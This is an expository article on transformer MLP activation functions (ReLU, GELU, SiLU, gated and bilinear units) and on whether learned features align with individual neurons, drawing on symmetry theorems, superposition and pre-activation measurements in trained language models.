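# Activation functions and neuron-aligned features: ReLU, GELU, SiLU, gated and bilinear layers

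## Neurons, features and the kinds of MLP unit compared

An activation function is a simple nonlinear function that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through it. Without one, a stack of layers would amount to a single linear map. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, use activation functions mainly in their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that alternate with attention. An MLP normally applies its activation function to each coordinate of its hidden layer separately, which distinguishes these coordinates, or neurons, from other directions in the same space. This matters to interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, because it is the usual explanation for why some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a left-facing curve in an image. The explanation is simplest for ReLU, the plainest activation function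 in common use. Language models have since moved to smoother functions and then to units that multiply two numbers together, and it is not obvious how much of the explanation still applies.

### The layer and its neurons

A transformer keeps a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. With x for the residual-stream vector, and leaving out bias terms, an ordinary MLP computes

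MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x).

The matrix W_in turns x into a longer list of numbers, the pre-activations. The elementwise nonlinearity f then acts on each of them separately, and W_out brings the result back to the length of x.

In *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) prefer to write the layer out one neuron at a time. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, together with its input weights w_in, its nonlinearity f and its output weights w_out. Its pre-activation is the number z = w_in·x, and it adds the vector f(z)·w_out to the residual stream. The input therefore controls only how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions. In the smaller of the two models in *Apertus* (2025), the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each hidden layer has 21,504, so the model's 32 layers contain 688,128 neurons.

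### From ReLU to gated units

ReLU(z) = max(0, z) passes positive numbers through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, which has a smooth curve where ReLU has a corner at zero. Its formula is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived it as the average output of a random switch that keeps the input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. SiLU, also called Swish, uses the sigmoid function in place of Φ, giving z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Hendrycks and Gimpel tried it in passing, and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed it as an activation function in its own right.

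GELU and SiLU are nearly the same function up to scaling. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate GELU as z·sigmoid(1.702z), which is SiLU with its input multiplied by 1.702 and its output divided by 1.702. A network can absorb both factors into its weights, so a GELU layer and a SiLU layer can compute nearly the same things. If one tied features to neurons more strongly than the other, the difference would have to come mostly from how training proceeds. Both functions also approach ReLU as pre-activations grow in magnitude, so how much a GELU or SiLU neuron differs from a ReLU neuron depends on the range of its pre-activations.

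A gated unit computes two dot products with the input, where an ordinary neuron computes one. The gate branch computes g = w_gate·x and applies a nonlinearity f, while the value branch computes v = w_value·x and applies none. The neuron's output is the product f(g)·v, which scales a fixed output vector, as in an ordinary neuron. *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparse activation in MLPs, follows common code in calling the value branch "up" and the output matrix "down", while Gerstner and Schütze call the value branch "in".

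In 2016, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which applies a sigmoid to its gate. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used it in the transformer's MLP and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid: ReLU in ReGLU, GELU in GEGLU (often written GeGLU), and SiLU in SwiGLU. Removing the nonlinearity gives the bilinear unit, (w·x)(v·x), which is the product of two linear functions of the input x.

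| Unit | Output of one neuron | z or g = −1 | 0 | 1 | Log-perplexity in Shazeer's test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.677 |
| GELU | zΦ(z) | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 1.679 |
| SiLU | z·sigmoid(z) | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g)·v | 0.269v | 0.5v | 0.731v | 1.663 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g)·v | 0 | 0 | v | 1.645 |
| GEGLU | gΦ(g)·v | −0.159v | 0 | 0.841v | 1.633 |
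| SwiGLU | g·sigmoid(g)·v | −0.269v | 0 | 0.731v | 1.636 |
| Bilinear | g·v | −v | 0 | v | 1.648 |

A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, and the outputs of GELU and SiLU neurons fall no lower than about −0.17 and −0.28. Gating removes this lower bound because v can be any number, so a SwiGLU neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of its output vector. Some asymmetry remains in the SwiGLU gate, whose multiplier stays small on the negative side, whereas the bilinear multiplier grows without limit on both sides.

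Shazeer trained one design, an encoder and a decoder of 12 layers each that filled in missing stretches of web text, once with each kind of MLP. A gated layer has three weight matrices where an ordinary one has two, so Shazeer cut its width from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. The three ungated functions had almost the same log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out text, and every gated variant scored lower. The bilinear unit, which has no nonlinearity inside it, achieved about two thirds of GEGLU's improvement over ReLU, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication. Shorter repeat runs varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the difference between GEGLU and SwiGLU is too small to be meaningful. Shazeer had no explanation for the gains and credited them to "divine benevolence".

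Gated units took a few years to be adopted. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) found that most large models still used GELU. In its own test on a set of language tasks, SwiGLU did slightly better, averaging 42.95 against GELU's 42.79. The team kept GELU because SwiGLU had seemed slower, but later traced the slowness to a layer width that suited the hardware badly and recommended SwiGLU for future models. Why gating helps remains poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which looks for an explanation in optimization dynamics. Developers chose gated units based on loss and compute, without considering whether anyone could interpret their neurons.

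### What current models use

SwiGLU is now the default in open-weight language models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) specifies it, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) specifies it for six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses it in research baselines built on the shapes of Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3. It is also standard in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many smaller MLPs, called experts. The hidden coordinates of each expert are neurons in the same sense as before. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 128 experts in the larger model, with four active for each token.

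Some models run a slightly different formula from the one in the table. OpenAI describes its SwiGLU in the model card as "unconventional, including clamping and a residual connection", and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) limits the value branch to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10. Recomputing a neuron's activation by hand therefore requires the model's own code.

Copying explains some of the uniformity. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the Hugging Face transformers library, a standard collection of model code. Of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, 39 take at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often from Llama, which uses SwiGLU. Türkoğlu points out that this figure overstates how alike the designs are, because the library encourages developers to write new models as edits of old ones. Google's Gemma models are the best-known models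 that use GeGLU, the other popular gate. The first report, *Gemma* (2024), names GeGLU, and Türkoğlu finds it in the library's Gemma code.

Some models from 2025 and 2026 still use ungated, elementwise activation functions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², in its experts. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) starts from Nano's weights and keeps nearly all its settings, so it presumably uses the same function. Apertus uses xIELU, which extends squared ReLU to negative inputs. It equals α_p z² + 0.5z for z > 0 and α_n(e^z − 1) − α_n z + 0.5z for z ≤ 0, where α_p and α_n are coefficients.

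None of the models just named has bilinear MLPs, which remain a research architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that bilinear MLPs reach the same loss as SwiGLU for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal data.

### Features, superposition and the neuron axes

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or computes with, usually as a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations move along that direction. It is hard to define the word more tightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards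 the third, but it assumes part of the answer to whether features lie on neurons, so the looser definition is safer for that question.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the smallest example from Elhage and colleagues, a model must compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features are present most of the time, the model represents only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

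When feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, reading along a neighbour's direction gives a false signal of cos 72°, or 0.31. Reading along either of the two far directions gives −0.81, which a ReLU turns into zero. The model can tolerate the remaining false signals because they do damage mainly when several features occur together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

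Suppose a ReLU neuron took the horizontal coordinate of this pentagon as its pre-activation, with one feature pointing along the axis. The five features would give it 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so it would fire for three of them. If those three were unrelated, the neuron would be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept.

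Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons might represent two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). There are no more features than dimensions, yet both neurons respond to both features because the feature directions are not aligned with the axes. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show why they are polysemantic.

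An MLP's architecture treats the axes of its hidden layer differently from any rotation of them, because the nonlinearity acts along those axes. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes. For GELU, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that the only transformations of the hidden layer that can be undone in this way are reorderings of the neurons.

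The other claim, neuron alignment, is that a feature in the trained model lies along one neuron's axis. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction has exactly one nonzero coordinate, and partially aligned if each has only a few. Reading the model's code is enough to establish a privileged basis, but alignment has to be measured in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues say that the architecture encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, because superposition pushes the other way. They could point to many clean neurons in vision models, such as curve detectors, but in 2022 such neurons seemed rare to them in large language models.

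Researchers disagree about how much the choice of unit affects whether features align with neurons. One view is that any elementwise nonlinearity, smooth or not, is enough to make the neuron axes privileged. Another is that smooth and gated units weaken the alignment, because they lack ReLU's sharp cut-off and, when gated, depend on two linear projections of the input. Pearce and colleagues argue that bilinear layers let an analyst study eigenvectors computed from the weights instead of neurons. A fourth view is that training and scale matter more than the activation function.

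## The case that any elementwise nonlinearity ties computation to neurons

The usual argument for privileged neuron axes is based on symmetry. If we could rotate a hidden layer as freely as the residual stream, its axes would be arbitrary, and a single neuron would be no better to study than a random direction. An elementwise nonlinearity rules out such rotations. On this view, its exact shape hardly matters, so GELU and SiLU privilege the neuron axes just as ReLU does.

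### The rotation test

Without an activation function, an MLP computes W_out W_in x. For any rotation matrix R, replacing W_in with R W_in and W_out with W_out R⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because W_out R⁻¹ R W_in = W_out W_in. But the replacement rotates the hidden vector, so a feature that lay along one neuron's axis may now be spread over hundreds of neurons. Elhage and colleagues state the argument for any invertible matrix, which also allows stretching and skewing.

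Once the layer has an elementwise nonlinearity σ again, the altered weights rotate the pre-activations z before σ acts on them, so the hidden vector becomes σ(Rz) instead of σ(z). Multiplying by R⁻¹ afterwards restores the old hidden vector only if σ(Rz) = Rσ(z).

For two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z = (1, −1), the order of applying ReLU and a 45° anticlockwise rotation matters. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which then rotates to (0.71, 0.71). The two results are a distance of 1 apart, which is 71% of z's length of 1.41. This percentage stays the same when z is scaled by any positive c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). With GELU and SiLU the order also matters, but the size of the mismatch relative to z depends on the scale.

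The mismatch also depends on the direction of z. For z = (2, 1), both pre-activations are positive before and after the rotation, so ReLU changes nothing in either order and the results agree. The order matters only for inputs where some pre-activation is negative before or after the rotation.

For this rotation, no matrix can repair the layer, whether R⁻¹ or any other. When z = (0, −1), the original layer outputs (0, 0) and the rotated one outputs (0.71, 0), so the matrix would have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0). Because matrix multiplication is linear, it would then send every multiple of (0.71, 0) to (0, 0), including (1.41, 0). But when z = (1, −1), the original layer outputs (1, 0) and the rotated one outputs (1.41, 0), so the matrix would have to send (1.41, 0) to (1, 0) instead.

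### Which changes of basis each function allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues answer the general question in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. Each A in the group is a change of basis that the next layer can undo exactly by multiplying by B⁻¹.

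With no activation function, the group contains every invertible matrix. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if the graph of σ is not a straight line and σ is differentiable at all but finitely many points, the group contains only matrices that reorder the neurons and rescale each one. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) relies on the same theorem for networks with tanh and sine activation functions.

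The proof compares slopes. Suppose that neuron i, after the change of basis, reads two of the old pre-activations, z_j and z_k, with nonzero weights a_ij and a_ik. Differentiating σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to z_j gives

a_ij σ′(a_ij z_j + a_ik z_k + …) = b_ij σ′(z_j).

If z_j is fixed and z_k varies, the right-hand side stays constant but the left-hand side changes, because the slope of σ is not constant. A new neuron therefore cannot depend on two of the old ones, which rules out every rotation that mixes axes. The proof assumes nothing else about the shape of σ.

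The activation function's shape does affect which rescalings leave the network's output unchanged. With ReLU, a neuron's input can be multiplied by any positive number, since dividing its output weights by the same number cancels the change. GELU, as noted earlier, allows only reorderings of neurons. The proof for GELU also works for SiLU, with the sigmoid in place of Φ, and the entries for squared ReLU and tanh below follow similarly from the general theorem.

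| Activation function | Changes of basis that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering neurons; multiplying each pre-activation by a positive number |
| Leaky ReLU, slope between 0 and 1 | Same as ReLU |
| Squared ReLU | Same as ReLU |
| GELU | Reordering neurons |
| SiLU | Reordering neurons |
| Sigmoid | Reordering neurons |
| Tanh | Reordering neurons; flipping signs |

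GELU and SiLU allow neurons only to be reordered, while ReLU also allows them to be rescaled by positive factors. This doesn't mean that GELU and SiLU tie features to neurons more tightly, because rescaling a neuron moves nothing off its axis. If anything, the rescalings strengthen the case for ReLU. If a direction has two nonzero coordinates, rescaling one of those neurons changes the direction. Godfrey and colleagues use this to prove that the whole ReLU group can preserve a finite set of directions only if each of them lies along a neuron axis. Reorderings alone don't single out the axes, because they also preserve the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1).

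GELU comes fairly close to allowing rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues measured the error from treating GELU(λz) as λ·GELU(z) when z is a standard normal variable. For large λ, the root-mean-square error grows as 0.127λ, which is about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of λ·GELU(z).

They also checked that the algebra matters in a trained network. They trained a five-layer convolutional classifier to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and then multiplied one layer's weights either by a random reordering and rescaling or by a random rotation. They froze the network up to and including that layer and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after reordering and rescaling than after rotation. The later layers evidently could not compensate for a rotation of the features they had been trained on. But that would be true even if every neuron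 in the layer were polysemantic, so the experiment does not show whether the features lay along neurons to begin with.

The theorem also doesn't measure how much a rotation disturbs an activation function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope s instead of setting them to zero. It has the same group as ReLU for any s between 0 and 1, and at s = 1 the group abruptly expands to all invertible matrices. But leaky ReLU equals s·z + (1 − s)·ReLU(z), and the first term passes the rotation test exactly, so the mismatch in the example above is (1 − s) times 71%. At s = 0.9 that is 7%, a tenth of the mismatch for ReLU, although the two functions have the same group. Godfrey and colleagues trained networks with a range of slopes, but accuracy fell from about 89% at small slopes to 73% at 0.9 and 42% at 1, and they found the comparison hard to interpret.

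### What the function fixes about its neurons

Godfrey and colleagues keep the number of neurons constant. But an MLP may have more neurons than its function needs, and the spare ones allow further rearrangements of the weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue these rearrangements for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They prove that each one acts on the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by reversing one of these operations. Here a feature is one neuron's activations across all inputs, a narrower sense than the one used so far.

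Adding can mean inserting two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so their contributions cancel. Duplicating can mean splitting a neuron into two copies, with each output weight divided between them, for example 30% and 70%. Scaling is the ReLU rescaling described above, or a sign flip for functions such as tanh. None of these operations blends two existing neurons into a new one, so having spare neurons still does not allow rotations.

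Some entries in the catalogue depend on the activation function. Any function is the sum of an even part, which has the same value at z and −z, and an odd part, which changes sign. Theiss and colleagues call an activation function even-linear if its odd part is a straight line, mz, and constant-odd if its even part is constant, as it is for the sigmoid and tanh. A function is positively homogeneous (of degree 1) if multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

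ReLU, GELU and SiLU are all even-linear with m = 1/2:

- ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2
- GELU(z) = z/2 + z(Φ(z) − 1/2)
- SiLU(z) = z/2 + z(sigmoid(z) − 1/2)

Only ReLU is also positively homogeneous. Rotation commutes with the linear term z/2 in the decomposition, so all of the mismatch in the rotation test comes from the even part. The even part is a sharp V for ReLU and a V with a rounded bottom for GELU and SiLU.

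Being even-linear also gives the three functions a freedom that the table above does not list. For each of them σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so turning a neuron round to read −w in place of w changes its output only by a linear function of the input. If several neurons turn round together, these changes can cancel. Theiss and colleagues give an example with a single input x and three ReLU neurons:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

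The network ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes a triangular bump that rises from zero at x = −1 to one at x = 0 and falls back to zero at x = 1. Reversing the sign inside every ReLU gives the same bump. At x = 0.5, the original neurons output 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the reversed ones output 0, 0 and 0.5, and both networks return 0.5. The thresholds stay at −1, 0 and 1, but each neuron is now active on the other side of its threshold. Labeling neurons by the inputs that activate them would therefore give different descriptions of two networks that compute the same function.

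Adding neurons further weakens the link between a network's function and its activations, because neurons whose outputs cancel can have any input weights. For XOR, a small logic task, Theiss and colleagues give examples of ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but differ almost completely in which inputs have similar hidden vectors.

A preference for small weights removes much of this freedom. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the length of its input weights, ‖w‖, and the length of its output weights, ‖a‖, but not their product. For a given product, ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² is smallest when the two lengths are equal. Neurons that cancel each other add to this sum without contributing to the output, so the smallest-norm network has none. In that network, according to Theiss and colleagues, how much each feature counts in the hidden layer's geometry matches its contribution to the function.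 If one neuron contributes four times as much as another, as measured by ‖w‖‖a‖, its input weights are twice as long, so its activations count four times as much in the dot products between hidden vectors.

The result holds only if the contributing neurons can reproduce the function without the other neurons. If a further independence condition also holds, the geometry is unique at every sufficient width. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, favours the same geometry, although training may not reach the minimum. The proof covers positively homogeneous functions, which include ReLU but not GELU or SiLU. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue is complete, and neither they nor Godfrey and colleagues analyse gated units.

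### How one feature can erase another

The theorems show that the next layer cannot undo a rotation, but they explain little about what the network loses. Informally, when a neuron mixes two features, its threshold allows one feature to erase the other.

Suppose that features A and B have strengths of zero or more, and that two neurons lie at 45° to them. One neuron receives 0.71(A − B) and the other 0.71(A + B). Without an activation function, the next layer can recover both strengths by adding and subtracting. With ReLU, the first neuron outputs zero whenever B is at least as strong as A, leaving only the sum. A = 1, B = 1 and A = 0, B = 2 then both give (0, 1.41), so whether A was present can't be determined from these two neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would pass both strengths through unchanged.

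A large positive bias on the first neuron would keep its pre-activation above zero and preserve the information. But ReLU would then leave that value unchanged, and the pair would compute a linear map. For the layer to compute anything nonlinear, some pre-activations must fall below a threshold, and each threshold applies to one neuron's coordinate.

Erasing information is sometimes useful. A neuron that computes ReLU(A − B) detects A in the absence of B, which may be the input required by the next layer. The neuron's input mixes A and B, but its output is a single feature, "A without B", aligned with the neuron's axis. Whether the neuron counts as aligned therefore depends on whether "aligned" refers to its input features or the feature it computes.

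The harm from unwanted erasure depends on how often the features occur together. If A and B each appear independently on half of all inputs, both are present in a third of the cases where at least one is. If each appears on 1% of inputs, both are present in only about 0.5% of those cases, so mixing them does little harm. A threshold also makes superposition less harmful when features are rare, as in the pentagon described earlier. The same nonlinearity therefore favors separate neurons for common features while allowing rare ones to share neurons.

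### From a privileged basis to aligned features

None of this means that features must align with individual neurons. The symmetry argument shows that rotating the hidden layer of a network with fixed weights would break it, but this would also be true of a network that had learned to spread every feature over fifty neurons. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis only as the minimum condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the possibility that concepts are not aligned with neurons back to work from 1986. That possibility led researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained dictionaries that rewrite activations as a few active directions out of many.

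If two networks trained from different random starting points represented the same features with single neurons, their hidden layers could be matched by reordering and rescaling the neurons. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on convolutional classifiers with about 91% accuracy, joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a small trainable connection. When the connection could be any linear map, the combined network kept nearly all its accuracy. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Low-rank connections that could mix neurons did worse, although they had more adjustable parameters. Matching neurons one to one therefore captures a good deal of what the two networks share. The remaining loss in accuracy would be expected if some features were spread over several neurons,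 differently in each network. In a residual network, a deeper design with skip connections, one-to-one matching lost considerably more accuracy.

Those who expect alignment reply that the incentive is strong because the network depends on the nonlinearity. Bird (2025) argues in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* that training should therefore arrange activations around the directions the nonlinearity favours. In Bird's small autoencoders, activations gathered around those directions even when the directions differed from the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating a layer of an image classifier made its units less interpretable if the layer ended in a ReLU, but not if it had no activation function.

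Recent work on language models also makes neuron alignment look more common than it did in 2022. Arora and colleagues find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Nick Cammarata concludes that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this finding important but in some ways overstated. These results count against the claim that superposition leaves few neurons readable, but they do not show that the activation function is responsible. Bird notes that initialisation, normalisation and the optimiser may also favour particular axes.

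The symmetry theorem is also not enough to support the reply. If ruling out rotations were the only thing that mattered, features would align with neurons equally well under ReLU, GELU, SiLU, or even a leaky ReLU with slope 0.99. An incentive to align that comes from erasure should depend on how sharply the function cuts off negative inputs and how often pre-activations fall in the range where it does so.

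## The case that smooth and gated units loosen the tie

If erasure ties features to neurons, the tie should be weaker in smooth and gated units, because GELU and SiLU are approximately linear near zero and the value branch of a gated unit has no threshold. On this view, the neuron axes in these layers are still privileged, but training is less likely to align features with them.

### How the tie depends on scale

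As noted earlier, only the even parts of ReLU, GELU and SiLU resist rotation, so the strength of the tie depends on how large they are relative to the linear half, z/2. ReLU's even part is always as large as its linear half. For SiLU, the ratio of the even part to the linear half is tanh(|z|/2), which is 46% at |z| = 1 but only 5% at |z| = 0.1. For GELU it is 2Φ(|z|) − 1, or 68% and 8% at the same points. Close to zero, GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.40z² and SiLU(z) ≈ z/2 + 0.25z², so making the pre-activation ten times smaller makes the even part about ten times smaller relative to the linear half.

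The 45° rotation test gives similar results. It compares rotating before the activation function with rotating after it. For pre-activations (c, −c), the linear halves are the same in either order, so the outputs differ by (e(√2c), −√2e(c)), where e is the function's even part. The table gives the length of this difference as a percentage of the length of the pre-activation vector.

| Pre-activations | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
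|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 71% | 7% | 4% |
| (1, −1) | 71% | 54% | 38% |
| (3, −3) | 71% | 71% | 66% |
| (10, −10) | 71% | 71% | 71% |

These percentages are an illustration calculated here from the formulas, not an established measure of neuron alignment. They would differ for other rotations and pre-activations.

The gap between GELU and SiLU comes only from the difference in scale noted earlier, since SiLU also reaches 54% at (1.7, −1.7). *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes the family z·sigmoid(βz), which includes SiLU and, approximately, GELU. The function is z/2 at β = 0, SiLU at β = 1 and close to ReLU when β is large. Changing β from 1 has the same effect as multiplying a SiLU neuron's input weights by β and dividing its output weights by β. Training can therefore make a SiLU neuron behave almost like a ReLU neuron or almost like a linear one, so the choice of SiLU does not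 determine the strength of the tie.

A design can unintentionally make SiLU nearly linear by keeping its inputs small, as the normalised transformer in *nGPT* (2024) shows. Its weight vectors and hidden states have length 1, so for random vectors the typical pre-activation has a magnitude of about 0.8 divided by the square root of the residual stream's width. At a width of 1,024 that is 0.025, and for inputs of that size SiLU's even part is about 1% of its linear part. *nGPT* therefore multiplies these pre-activations by the square root of the width so that SiLU's nonlinearity has an effect.

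A construction in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) depends on scale in the same way. It separates two classes of points using pairs of neurons with pre-activations κg and −κg. Adding the outputs of a pair cancels their linear parts and leaves twice the even part. Any positive κ works for ReLU, but for GELU or SiLU the proof requires κ to exceed a minimum proportional to how far the function dips below zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller values may also work.

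### Where pre-activations fall in trained models

How much this matters depends on the pre-activations of real models. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) recorded them for Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and Llama 7B, which uses SwiGLU. They then replaced Falcon's GELU and the SiLU in Llama's gate with ReLU and trained each model a little further. Afterwards, 94% of Falcon's hidden values and 62% of Llama's were exactly zero. The distributions of pre-activations barely changed during this extra training, so roughly the same shares must have been negative in the original models.

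Those shares don't show how far below zero the values lay. At −0.1 SiLU is almost linear, whereas at −5 it outputs only −0.03. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) reports magnitudes for two small SwiGLU language models. In the model with 9 million parameters, 2.7% of gate pre-activations exceeded 0.88, compared with 5.0% in the model with 30 million. These values supplied 34% and 51% of the gate's output, respectively, measured as a sum of squares, and about half of the output after multiplication by the value branch. Above 0.88, SiLU's even part is at least 41% of its linear half. Much of these layers' output therefore comes from a range where the gate curves noticeably, even though a typical pre-activation lies below it.

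Ge and colleagues also trained models with a gate that rises to a peak at 0.88 and then falls back to zero. The loss stayed within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's, but the region beyond the peak now supplied only 8% to 10% of the gate's squared output. The networks evidently adapted their use of the gate to its shape, which supports the idea that training determines how strongly a layer depends on its nonlinearity. However, the models had only 30 million parameters, which is very small for a language model.

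For larger models, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole vector of gate pre-activations with the same vector after SiLU. It does so for tokens on which a few coordinates of the residual stream become extremely large. If all the pre-activations were close to zero, the two vectors would point the same way (a cosine similarity near 1) and the second would be half as long. None of the six models fits that description:

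| Model | Cosine similarity | Length after SiLU ÷ length before |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Deepseek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In LLaMA-2-7B, SiLU leaves the vector nearly unchanged, so large positive entries dominate it. In QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU removes more than 80% of the length, so large negative entries dominate. The law of cosines gives the length of SiLU's even part from these two numbers. That length is between 64% and 100% of what ReLU's would be, so SiLU is well outside its near-linear range on these tokens. The tokens are unusual, though, and a few very large entries can determine a vector's length.

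In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fits the best possible linear map to each MLP in three small language models. In GPT-2, the linear map explains 99.6% of the variance in one layer's output and 22% in another's. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function (GELU), but the fit varies differently across its layers. Replacing the second layer's MLP with its linear fit raises perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia-160m. In llama-160m, which uses SwiGLU, the linear fits explain between 37% and 98% of the variance. Whipp concludes that near-linearity is a property of individual trained layers rather than of the activation function.

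The neuron axes can matter little to the overall computation in a layer that is almost linear, so near-linearity is good evidence that the tie is loose in some places. However, high scores for linear fits should be read with some caution. In GPT-2's second layer, one output coordinate has about 100 times the median variance, so a fit can score well by getting a few coordinates right. A layer can also be linear overall because its neurons' nonlinearities cancel.

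Large pre-activations, like small ones, can make a neuron nearly linear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) points out that GELU is roughly the identity above 1 and roughly zero below −3, so a neuron that stays in one of these ranges acts nearly linearly. A ReLU neuron that stays on one side of zero also acts linearly, so this gives smooth functions no freedom that ReLU lacks.

If small pre-activations were the main cause, the part of a GELU layer's output that the linear map misses should be mostly quadratic, following the 0.40z² term. Whipp added a quadratic correction to each linear fit and usually gained less than one percentage point of explained variance, and at most 13. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the correction had 16 product terms, while a GPT-2 layer has 3,072 neurons, each of which could contribute its own squared term.

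Other measurements suggest that pre-activation distributions depend on the architecture and the activation function. *IGLU* (2026) found that extreme pre-activations were rarer in trained transformers than in a ResNet, an image classifier, and attributes much of the distribution's shape to normalisation. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small set of neurons with unusually irregular distributions. The irregularities were on the positive side in a ReLU model and on the negative side in GELU and SwiGLU models, so training seems to place structure where the activation function can pass it on.

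### What passes below zero

For negative inputs, SiLU falls to a minimum of −0.278 at z = −1.278, then rises back towards zero as z decreases further. GELU has a shallower minimum of −0.170 at z = −0.752. A neuron with either function can therefore output a small negative value where a ReLU neuron would output zero.

Smooth units weaken the argument from erasure. In the earlier example, two neurons receive 0.71(A − B) and 0.71(A + B) from features A and B. With ReLU, the inputs A = 1, B = 1 and A = 0, B = 2 both give (0, 1.41), so the next layer receives the same values for both. With SiLU, the first input gives (0, 1.14) and the second gives (−0.28, 1.14). The information about A survives, but the first neuron's outputs differ by only 0.28, while its pre-activations differ by 1.41.

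The dip is a poor channel in other respects. Its depth is limited, and because the curve falls and then rises, two different pre-activations can give the same output: SiLU maps both −0.5 and −2.5 to about −0.19. A later layer could distinguish either of them from −10, which SiLU maps almost to zero, but could not distinguish them from each other. *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of a SwiGLU gate into regions and calls the one beyond the turning point suppressive, because a more negative gate there pushes the output back towards zero.

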